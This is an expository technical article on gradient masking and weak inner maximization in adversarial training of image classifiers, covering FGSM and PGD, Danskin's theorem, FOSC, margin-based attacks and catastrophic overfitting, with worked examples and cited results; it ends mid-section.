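# Gradient masking and weak inner maximization in adversarial training

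## How adversarial training works and what it claims

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning model, usually an image classifier, resist inputs altered to make it fail. During training, an attack algorithm searches for a small change to each image that makes the classifier do as badly as possible, and the classifier then learns from the altered image. Researchers judge the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every change the attacker is allowed to make. Nobody can compute that share exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly. Training and evaluation therefore both rely on an approximate search, and a network can score well merely because the search is poor. The best-known cause is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients,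 the slopes that an attack follows, no longer lead to errors that still exist.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong, though it still looks ordinary to a person. Researchers described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that an attacker can produce it with little computation. The researchers tested a kind of network that misread about 1% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST test set. When they changed each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network misread 89.4% of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

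One explanation for adversarial examples is that many tiny changes to an input add up. A linear model scores an image by multiplying each of its n input values by a weight and summing the results. If the weights have average absolute value m, an attacker who shifts every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The change in score therefore grows with n, even though each input value shifts by only ε.

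To make "small" exact, researchers fix a perturbation set, the collection of changes the attacker may choose from. The usual set allows any change that moves no single input value by more than ε. It is called an ℓ∞ ball, though its shape is a box. The standard test case is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move every value up or down by at most eight levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defences, uses this limit. Researchers choose it so that no allowed change should alter the image's true label.

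The changes allowed within the box look small, but the box contains too many images for a computer to check one by one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and allowing 17 whole-number choices for each gives about 10^3780 possible images around a single photograph. Some exact methods avoid checking every image, but none scales to large networks, and the exact problem is NP-hard even for a network with one layer.

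The box also covers only a narrow range of what an attacker might do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that it matches real threats poorly, but they defend it because it is well defined and because a model that fails against attacks inside it will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

How much the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send the model inputs and read its outputs. In a transfer attack, a common black-box method, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model and tries them on the target. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) warn in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*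 that the success of a transfer attack depends heavily on how similar the two models are, so surviving one is weak evidence of robustness. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has full knowledge because, as in cryptography, a defence that depends on keeping its design secret fails once someone learns the design.

### The training problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which most later work adopted:

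```
minimize over θ:   ρ(θ) = E(x,y)~D [  max   L(θ, x + δ, y)  ]
                                     δ in S
```

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. D is the distribution that images and labels come from, and E is the average over it. S is the perturbation set, δ is one change from that set, and L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. So ρ(θ) is the average loss when each image is changed by the δ in S that raises its loss the most.

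The maximum is inside the minimum, so the attacker moves after the defender fixes the weights. The inner maximization finds that maximum for fixed weights, which is the same problem as attacking a given network. The outer update adjusts the weights in response.

Training alternates between the two. One step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of images and labels from the training set.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run the attack on each image, which yields a change δ for each.
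3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images x + δ, and move the weights a small distance against it.

It is not obvious that step 3 lowers ρ, because the worst change to the image depends on the weights and the update does not account for this. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined by a maximum, justifies the step. If δ* is the only maximizer, the gradient of the maximum equals the ordinary gradient at δ*, with δ* held fixed. A training step can therefore treat the attacked image as plain data, provided the attack found the worst case.

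Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. The loss has points where it is not differentiable, but they expect these to be harmless because training almost never lands on one. A more serious problem is that their attack finds local maxima, which may not be the highest points in S. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region S′ in which the local maximum is the global one. The update then provably lowers the worst loss over S′, but the theorem guarantees nothing about the rest of S.

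### Two ways to run the inner search

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the cheapest attack in common use. It treats the loss as a straight-line function of the image, so that L(θ, x + δ, y) is approximately L(θ, x, y) plus the product of δ with the gradient. Under a limit of ε per value, the best choice is to push every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

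```
FGSM
  g = gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to x
  return x + ε · sign(g)
```

For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst case. For a deep network it is an approximation, accurate only to the extent that the loss is close to linear across the box of allowed perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, and cut the error on digits altered by the same one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

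Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so it can follow a loss surface that bends. (It climbs the loss, despite the name.)

```
PGD with K steps of size α
  δ = random, every value between −ε and ε
  repeat K times:
      g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
      δ = δ + α · sign(g)
      δ = clip every value of δ to the range −ε to ε
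  return x + δ
```

The clipping line performs the projection, moving any point that leaves the box back to the nearest point inside it. The attack starts from a random point so that it doesn't depend on the gradient at the original image, which may be unhelpful. An attacker with more time can add restarts, running the whole procedure from several random points and keeping the result with the highest loss.

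For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a seven-step attack that used a step size of two colour levels and could change each pixel value by at most eight levels in total. They used no restarts in training, reasoning that each image is used many times and gets a new random start each time.

Each PGD step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) therefore estimates that training with K steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as normal training. In its CIFAR-10 timings, normal training took 780 minutes and seven-step training took 5,418. FGSM training needs only two such passes per batch, one for the attack and one to update the weights (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020, *Fast is better than free*). This difference gives researchers a continuing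 incentive to train with a weaker attack.

### The guarantee and its condition

Mądry and colleagues wanted to defend against every attack in the perturbation set, whereas earlier defences had targeted particular known attacks. They argued that if the largest loss over the set is small, then the loss is small for every change in the set, so no allowed change can fool the network.

The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If this loss is below log 2, about 0.69, the correct label has more than half the probability, so the network chooses it. The network therefore labels an image correctly everywhere in the box if the worst loss for that image is below 0.69. Since losses are never negative, an average worst loss of ρ also means that the share of images whose worst loss reaches 0.69 is at most ρ/0.69. For example, an average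 worst loss of 0.07 would limit the share of vulnerable images to about 10%.

This argument is valid for the true maximum. PGD returns the loss at one point in the box, which is at most the maximum. The argument fails if that value replaces the maximum, because the loss can be small at one point and very large at another. The guarantee therefore needs a separate reason to believe that PGD comes close to the maximum.

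The strict version was out of reach on CIFAR-10 anyway. Mądry and colleagues' best network classified 45.8% of test images correctly under their hardest white-box attack. The other 54.2% each had a loss of at least 0.69, so the average worst loss on the test set was at least 0.37. For CIFAR-10, the work offered an accuracy figure, which depends on the quality of the search in the same way.

### Evidence that the search was nearly complete

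A loss surface over thousands of dimensions could have peaks of very different heights, and PGD could get stuck on a low one near its starting point. To test for this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times from random starting points around the same image and tracked the loss. The loss rose quickly, levelled off after a small number of steps, and ended at similar values across runs, especially on CIFAR-10.

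They then repeated the search from 100,000 random starts for each of five test images per dataset, on networks with and without adversarial training. For every image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster with no extreme outliers. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as two random points in the box and at angles close to 90 degrees. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. This suggests that the loss has many separate peaks of nearly equal height, so it would hardly matter which one an attack reaches.

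From this they conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if attackers with limited computing power cannot break it. They acknowledged that the experiments do not rule out isolated peaks with a much larger loss, and only make it likely that gradient methods will have trouble finding them.

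This is real evidence, and more than most defences of the time had, but it is limited. The experiment with 100,000 restarts covers only a handful of images, and a box in 3,072 dimensions has 2^3072 corners, so even that many starts sample almost none of it. More importantly, every run used the same rule for choosing a direction, so agreement among the runs shows only that PGD is consistent. If the gradients around an image led away from the model's errors, all 100,000 runs could agree and still miss them.

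*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) proves that projected gradient ascent gets close to a local maximum of the loss in a polynomial number of steps, with high probability. The proof covers a wide two-layer network with random, untrained weights, and it puts a small limit on the total length of the perturbation instead of the change per pixel. The result supports the observation that PGD increases the loss quickly. Whether the local maximum it reaches in a trained deep network is close to the global maximum remains an empirical question.

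### An error that runs one way

The accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported for their larger CIFAR-10 network varies considerably with the attack, even though the weights are the same in every row.

| Attack, ε = 8/255 | Images still labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD-7, transferred from a normally trained copy | 86.0% |
| PGD-7, transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
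| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD-7, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD-20, white-box | 45.8% |

The first transfer attack alone would have given a robust accuracy of 86%. The true value is at most 45.8%, because each image misclassified under any attack is a proven error. A network of the same design without adversarial training kept only 3.5% accuracy under PGD-20, so the training clearly improved robustness. Later attacks reduced the 45.8% further but did not eliminate it.

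Uesato and colleagues point out that the loss measured with an attack is biased downwards from the true worst-case loss. Testing more images does not remove this bias, because it comes from the search around each image. In ordinary test accuracy, by contrast, sampling error can go in either direction and shrinks as the sample grows. Random testing is no substitute for an attack. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion.

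*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same asymmetry from the attacker's side. An attacker needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to show that none can. A proof of robustness gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, often far below the accuracy measured with actual attacks. Without a proof, an image that survives an attack counts towards the reported accuracy whether its box contains no adversarial example or the search missed one.

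## What goes wrong when the inner search falls short

Take one image and a network with weights θ. Write G(θ) for the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set, and g(θ) for the loss at the point where the attack stops. That point lies in the set, so g can never exceed G:

```
g(θ) ≤ G(θ)
gap(θ) = G(θ) − g(θ) ≥ 0
```

Robustness depends on the worst loss, G, but the training loop computes and lowers only the found loss, g. The found loss can fall because the worst loss has fallen or because the gap between them has widened while the worst loss stayed the same or even rose, and the training curve looks the same in both cases.

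The outer update treats the attacked image as fixed data, so it widens the gap only as a side effect. Lowering the loss at one point in the box may not lower it elsewhere, and if a weight change happens to send the next attack to a harmless point, later updates have little to correct. Mądry and colleagues saw this in networks trained with FGSM, which resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. The same inequality, reversed, applies to a planner that trains against the worst environment its search can find.

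### An example with one input value

Suppose the image has a single input value, which the attacker may move by at most ε = 1. There are two classes, so a loss above 0.69 means a misclassification. For the current weights, let the loss be

```
L(δ) = 0.2 − 0.2δ + δ² + 1.3δ³        for −1 ≤ δ ≤ 1
```

At δ = 0 the slope is −0.2, so FGSM moves the full distance to the left. It lands at δ = −1, where the loss is 0.10, half the loss on the unchanged input. PGD with small steps also moves left but stops near δ = −0.60, where the slope reaches zero and the loss is 0.40. Neither attack finds an error. The true maximum loss is 2.3, at δ = 1, and every change above about 0.59 makes the network fail. These changes make up a fifth of the allowed range.

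The loss has a valley at δ ≈ 0.09, and PGD climbs to the true maximum from any start to the right of that valley. A uniform random start therefore succeeds about 46% of the time, and at least one of five starts succeeds about 95% of the time. These odds depend on how much of the box leads to the highest peak, and nobody knows that share for a real network. If it were 1%, at least one of five starts would succeed about 5% of the time, and an attacker would need about 300 starts to reach 95%.

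To model the outer update, we add a term θδ to the loss, where θ is a single weight that starts at 0. The derivative of the loss with respect to θ is δ, which is negative at both the FGSM point and the PGD point, so training on either one raises θ. By the time θ reaches 0.1, the loss that FGSM finds has dropped from 0.10 to zero, which would look like perfect training to a researcher watching only that loss. The loss that PGD finds when started from 0 has dropped from 0.40 to 0.34, but the true maximum has risen from 2.3 to 2.4.

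Random starts fix the problem in this example. About 46% of updates then use δ = 1 and the rest use δ = −0.60, so the average derivative is about +0.13. As a result, θ decreases on average, which lowers the true maximum. This fix would fail if fewer than about 37% of starts reached the higher peak.

### What Danskin's theorem allows

Danskin's theorem is the usual reason for treating an attacked image as plain data, and it says more than its common summary. It requires a closed and bounded perturbation set and a loss whose gradient with respect to the weights exists and varies continuously. Let Δ*(θ) be the set of all changes that reach the maximum. If the weights move in a direction h, the worst loss changes at the rate

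```
G′(θ; h) = max over δ in Δ*(θ) of   h · ∇θ L(θ, x + δ, y)
```

If there is only one maximizer, this reduces to the ordinary gradient at that point, and a short step against it lowers G. When there are several, a step lowers G only if it lowers the loss at all of them.

Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion, stated as a corollary, that the negative gradient at any maximizer is a descent direction if it is nonzero. They show that G rises along the gradient and infer that it falls in the opposite direction. That inference is sound for a smooth function, but when several maximizers tie, G can have a kink like the bottom of a V, where it rises in both directions.

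*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample to the corollary. Cevher, a coauthor, presents a very small counterexample in his lecture slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximizer. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and the update makes θ negative. The worst-case loss is |θ|, so this update increases it, however small the learning rate.

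The problem can also occur when an update could improve the weights, unlike at θ = 0. Suppose a network has two weights, and two input changes, A and B, tie for the highest loss, with weight gradients (2, 1) at A and (−1, 1) at B. Training on A with learning rate η lowers the loss at A by 5η but raises the loss at B by η, so the worst loss goes up. Combining one third of A's gradient with two thirds of B's gives (0, 1), and a step against that gradient with the same learning rate lowers both losses by η.

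Latorre and colleagues built a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), on this idea. According to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), DDi collects a finite set of adversarial examples for the same input and looks for the weighted combination of their gradients that best approximates the steepest descent of the worst loss.

It is less clear how much the counterexample matters in practice. Exact ties should be rare, and if A's loss exceeds B's by 0.01 in the example above, training on A alone lowers the worst loss for any learning rate below 0.01. But near-ties seem to be common. Cevher's slides show that attacks from different starting points end far apart with similar losses, as in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Random starts help here too. If the attack returns A and B equally often, the average gradient is (0.5, 1), and a step against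 it lowers both losses.

Latorre and colleagues report mixed results on CIFAR-10. In networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalization (which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics of the current batch), DDi was more stable than PGD and gained robustness faster early in training. PGD still did better in networks with batch normalization and the usual kinked activation, ReLU, and they say current theory cannot explain why. The counterexample invalidates a proof that people had relied on, but it does not show that PGD training fails.

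All of this assumes that the attack finds a true maximizer. If it doesn't, the theorem does not apply. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges this but still uses adversarial training because it works well empirically. The smaller region S′ that Mądry and colleagues use in that case may not help. In the one-dimensional example, the largest region in which the PGD point is the highest runs from −1 to about 0.43. It covers 71% of the allowed range but contains none of the errors, which all lie above 0.59.

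They also made a more modest argument that if the attack finds a real adversarial example, training on it at least lowers the loss at that point. This is correct and probably explains much of why the method works. But the argument doesn't apply when the attack returns a point that the network already classifies correctly, as both attacks do in the example.

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that a substantially suboptimal attack can make the outer update misleading, and that researchers usually stop the inner search early. They ran two attacks from AutoAttack, a standard evaluation suite, on 88 CIFAR-10 images with up to 500 steps. The number of steps an attack needed to find its best value varied from image to image, and the suite's default limit usually stopped the search too soon. Even 500 steps were sometimes too few, while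 attacks used in training typically take only seven or ten.

Even an exact inner search does not guarantee a robust classifier. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study a linear classifier in a game where attacker and defender alternate best responses. They prove that this process may never converge, even though the game has a unique equilibrium with a robust classifier. Ordinary adversarial training updates the weights in small steps instead of jumping to a best response, so the proof does not show that PGD training behaves this way.

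### Checking whether the search has finished

The gap G − g is unobservable, but a researcher can at least check whether an attack stopped too early. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure for this, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let x₀ be the original image, x the attacked image, and ∇ the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x. Then

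```
FOSC(x) = max over x′ in the box of  (x′ − x) · ∇
        = ε‖∇‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, ∇⟩
```

Here ‖∇‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the angle brackets denote the dot product. The result is the most the loss could still rise inside the box if the gradient stayed constant. It is never negative, and it is zero when the gradient is zero or when the attack has already pushed every input value to its limit in the direction of the gradient's sign.

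In the one-dimensional example, the measure takes these values:

| Point | Loss | Slope | FOSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, δ = 0 | 0.20 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| FGSM, δ = −1 | 0.10 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| PGD from 0, δ ≈ −0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| True maximum, δ = 1 | 2.30 | 5.7 | 0 |

The FOSC of 3.4 correctly indicates that FGSM's search is unfinished. The slope at −1 points back into the box, so the loss would rise immediately if the perturbation moved that way. But FOSC is zero at both the PGD point and the true maximum, so it cannot detect that a search has ended at the wrong peak. FOSC also shrinks with the gradient, so it can be low because the loss surface is flat. At the starting point it is only 0.2, although the loss could rise by 2.1.

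Within those limits, FOSC tracks attack strength well. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, attacked the test images in the same way, and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had higher loss and lower accuracy, in a roughly linear relation. The researchers then trained networks with 20-step attacks, using a different step size for each. Step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks and the FOSC values closest to zero. The distribution of the training loss was almost the same for every step size, so the loss alone would not have revealed the difference.

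They also replaced PGD with FGSM, a weaker attack, for the first 20 of 120 epochs (passes through the training data). The final network was more robust, and PGD converged better late in training. They concluded that very strong attacks are unnecessary early on and may do harm. Their "dynamic" training method therefore stops the attack on each image once its FOSC falls below a threshold, and lowers that threshold from 0.5 to zero as training proceeds.

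On the large network design that Mądry and colleagues used, dynamic training raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 45.8% to 48.7%. Accuracy rose only from 46.8% to 47.3% under an attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss function, which is based on differences between class scores. Most of the gain therefore disappeared when the attack maximized a loss other than the one used in training.

Wang and colleagues also prove that dynamic training converges. If every attack stops with FOSC at most c, the average squared gradient of the worst-case training loss falls to at most 2M²c/μ as training continues. M measures how fast the weight gradient changes with the input, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves downwards around its peak. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (2020) similarly bounds the error in the computed gradient in terms of how far the attack falls short of the maximum.

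Wang and colleagues assume in their proof that the loss is strongly concave over the box, with constant μ, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak. An attack with a small FOSC, c, must then be close to that peak, at a squared distance of at most c/μ. But Mądry and colleagues measured many separate peaks with dips between them, which a concave function cannot have. The proof doesn't cover such losses, so it cannot rule out that an attack with a small FOSC has stopped at the wrong peak.

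### Raising the loss without causing an error

Robust accuracy counts errors, but the discussion so far has judged the inner search by how high a loss it finds, and a higher loss doesn't always mean an input is closer to being misclassified. A network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. The standard loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the correct label's probability. With two classes, a higher loss always means the input is closer to an error or further into one. With ten classes, the answer is guaranteed to be wrong only when the loss is above 2.30. Between 0.69 and 2.30, it can be right or wrong.

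Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that having the attacker maximize cross-entropy undermines the standard formula. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A defender who lowers this bound also limits the error, but an attacker who raises it may leave the error at zero.

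They illustrate this with two possible outputs. With ten classes, their example works out as follows:

| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | right |
| Output B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | wrong |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy can miss a misclassification inside the box of allowed perturbations. If one perturbation gives a higher loss but leaves the prediction correct, and another gives a lower loss but makes the prediction wrong, the attack chooses the first, and the network is counted as having withstood the attack. This happens even when the attack finds the global maximum of the loss, so taking more steps or escaping local maxima would not fix it.

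Robey and colleagues instead give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, the negative margin is the score of class j minus the score of the correct class. The attacker searches for the change and the wrong class that together maximize this margin. If the maximum is positive, the network makes an error there; otherwise, no allowed change causes one. The defender still minimizes cross-entropy at the point the attacker found, so one player's gain is no longer the other's loss and the game is non-zero-sum.

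In practice, their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a gradient search for each wrong class, nine for CIFAR-10, and keeps the best result. The equivalence between margin and error is exact only at the true maximum, and BETA uses gradient steps, as PGD does, so it can stop at a local maximum instead. Changing the objective therefore fixes the mismatch but not the problem of local maxima. In the one-dimensional example there are two classes, so the margin has the same peaks as the loss, and BETA started from 0 with small steps would also stop at δ = −0.60.

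BETA performed well as an attack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available. With 30 steps and a single start, it reduced their accuracy to within 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points of their accuracy under AutoAttack, which ran 100 steps with five restarts. An existing attack that also targets specific wrong classes did at least as well on all nine, so the evidence favours objectives of this kind in general rather than BETA in particular.

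Cross-entropy is also vulnerable to the limits of computer arithmetic. Its gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. If the correct class's score leads by 20 points, that factor is about two in a billion, smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit numbers near 1. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, identify rounding and underflow (values too small to store, which become zero) as key reasons why PGD with cross-entropy overestimates robustness. They rescale the scores by the top class's lead before computing the loss, and report stronger attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than with cross-entropy or existing margin losses.

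For training, the benefit of the new objective is narrower. Robey and colleagues trained mid-sized networks with several methods and ran five attacks on each. They tested the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out data, and the last one. The table gives the lowest of the five accuracies, which is the tightest upper bound:

| Training method | Clean accuracy, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, best checkpoint | Lowest accuracy under attack, last checkpoint |
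|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| MART (a variant of PGD training), 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

PGD and BETA training are within two points of each other at their best checkpoints, so the mismatch between loss and error does little harm to PGD training at its peak. By the end of training, PGD training has lost about four points to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines as training continues, while BETA training has lost almost nothing. Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the use of cross-entropy for the attack. Their results fit that explanation, but BETA also runs nine searches per image where PGD runs one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the new objective from that of a broader search.

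## Single-step training and its sudden collapse

Training against one gradient step needs the least compute of any form of adversarial training and is the clearest case of gradient masking. The masking appears during ordinary training, without anyone designing it.

### Two ways to a low training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, wrote out what single-step training minimizes:

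```
minimize over θ:   average of  L(θ, x + δ₁, y)
where              δ₁ = ε · sign(gradient of L(θ, x, y) with respect to x)
```

The weights θ determine both the loss at the attacked image and the attack δ₁ itself, so a flexible network can bring this average close to zero in two ways. It can become robust, so that no change in the perturbation set raises the loss much. Or it can reach what Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, where the gradient at x no longer points towards high loss and the step leads to a point with low loss, as FGSM's does in the one-dimensional example. Each update treats the attacked image as fixed, so it does not directly optimize for the degenerate minimum, but the training loss does not penalize that minimum either.

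They found this state in an Inception v3 network that Alexey Kurakin and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The training attack took one step of up to 16/256 towards the class the network considered least likely. Against a normally trained copy, this attack achieved on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack achieved. Against the adversarially trained network, it achieved only 7%, and the average cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

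A flat loss surface could not explain this, because the adversarially trained network had larger gradients on average than the normal one. Plots showed that the loss curved sharply very close to each image, so a gradient computed at the image described only that small neighbourhood.

### Two cheap attacks that found the errors

If the gradient is misleading only near the image, an attacker can compute it somewhere else. Tramèr and colleagues did this by transferring single-step examples from other networks and by designing a white-box attack that first moves ε/2 in a random direction, then uses the remaining ε/2 for a gradient step. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that each network misclassified at ε = 16/256. "Single-step" marks the adversarially trained networks.

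| Attack | Inception v3, normal | Inception v3, single-step | Inception ResNet v2, normal | Inception ResNet v2, single-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One gradient step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One gradient step, best transfer | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

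The adversarially trained Inception v3 has an error of 26.6% under the attack it was trained on, close to its 22.0% error on clean images. But an attacker without access to its weights did better than one who used its gradients. The random step raised the error to 64.8%, more than two full gradient steps did, so a random direction was more useful to the attacker than the gradient close to the image.

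Perturbations computed on this network were also weak against other networks. They fooled a normal Inception v4 on 31.1% of images, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the normal Inception v3. The network had made the attack produce weak perturbations, rather than simply memorizing how to resist strong ones.

The results on MNIST at ε = 0.3 were similar. One small convolutional network misclassified 3.7% of digits under white-box FGSM, 17.1% when a random step preceded FGSM, and 29.3% when the adversarial examples came from a different architecture. A network that randomly drops input pixels during training was the exception, with error rates of 11.6% under FGSM and 11.1% with the random step. The same design without dropout had error rates of 4.3% and 40.6%.

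Training on the random-step attack did not make the network robust on MNIST either. The network correctly classified more than 90% of random-step examples but only 18.0% of examples from a 20-step PGD attack.

### Borrowing attacks from other networks

The degenerate minimum is reachable because the strength of the attack depends on the weights of the network in training. Ensemble adversarial training reduces this dependence by generating each batch's attacked images from either the current network or one of several networks trained earlier. Those earlier networks' weights are fixed, so the network in training cannot make their attacks weaker.

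For Inception ResNet v2, this lowered the worst error over a suite of transfer attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, while error on clean images rose from 19.8% to 20.2%. It also reduced the masking, as the single-step attack now reached 14% of the iterative attack's loss, up from 8%. The network won the first round of a 2017 competition in which attackers had no access to the defences.

Ensemble training did not improve white-box robustness. The random-step and iterative attacks caused about as many errors as they did on the network trained against its own single steps. The accompanying theorem covers only future transfer attacks that are not much stronger than those used in training. Ensemble training therefore helps against transfer attacks but still solves the inner maximization for the current weights poorly.

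### Wong and colleagues revive FGSM

These results, and Mądry and colleagues' earlier report that FGSM training failed, made single-step training look unworkable. In 2020, Wong and colleagues showed that it could work with a small change. They started each FGSM step from a random point anywhere in the box and clipped the result back to the box. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 under a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten restarts.

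| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1% | 38.9% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The zeros in the table result from what Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. For many epochs, FGSM training produces a reasonably robust network. Then, within an epoch or two, accuracy under PGD drops to zero even on the training images, while the network still classifies FGSM adversarial examples correctly. A five-step PGD attack on a single training batch can detect this, so a researcher can stop training in time, though stopping early lowers clean accuracy.

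When single-step training doesn't collapse, the robustness it produces is real. On MNIST, an exact verifier proved that a small FGSM-trained network classified 96.8% of test digits correctly under every change of up to 0.1 per pixel, compared with 96.7% for a PGD-trained one. So a weak inner search does not always lead to gradient masking. Wong and colleagues concluded that defenders need strong attacks only for evaluation, not for training.

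That conclusion turned out to depend on training length and ε. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) found that the random start raised the largest workable ε on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again zero.

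### Why the random start helps

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making training examples more varied. FGSM from the original image always moves every pixel value by exactly ε, so training never includes smaller changes, and the network may learn to resist only perturbations at the corners of the box.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether variety in the perturbations matters by running PGD-10 and then moving each perturbation to a corner of the ℓ∞ ball before training on it. This should have lowered accuracy under attack if variety mattered, but accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training.

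Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. Part of the gradient step cancels the random displacement, and clipping shortens the perturbation further. With a step of 10/255, the average length matches that of a plain FGSM step of about 7/255. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the region where the gradient is accurate. They therefore trained with FGSM at 7/255 without a random start, using early stopping in every run. Accuracy under PGD was 45.4%, compared with 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM at the full 8/255.

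*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes that the random start also helps the network recover once a collapse begins. In its experiments, FGSM training without a random start stayed robust if it switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse appeared. The network went through several cycles of collapse and recovery. This explanation is compatible with the one based on length, which concerns how a collapse starts rather than how it ends.

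FGSM is exact when the gradient is constant across the box, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds:

```
gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ),   η random in the box
```

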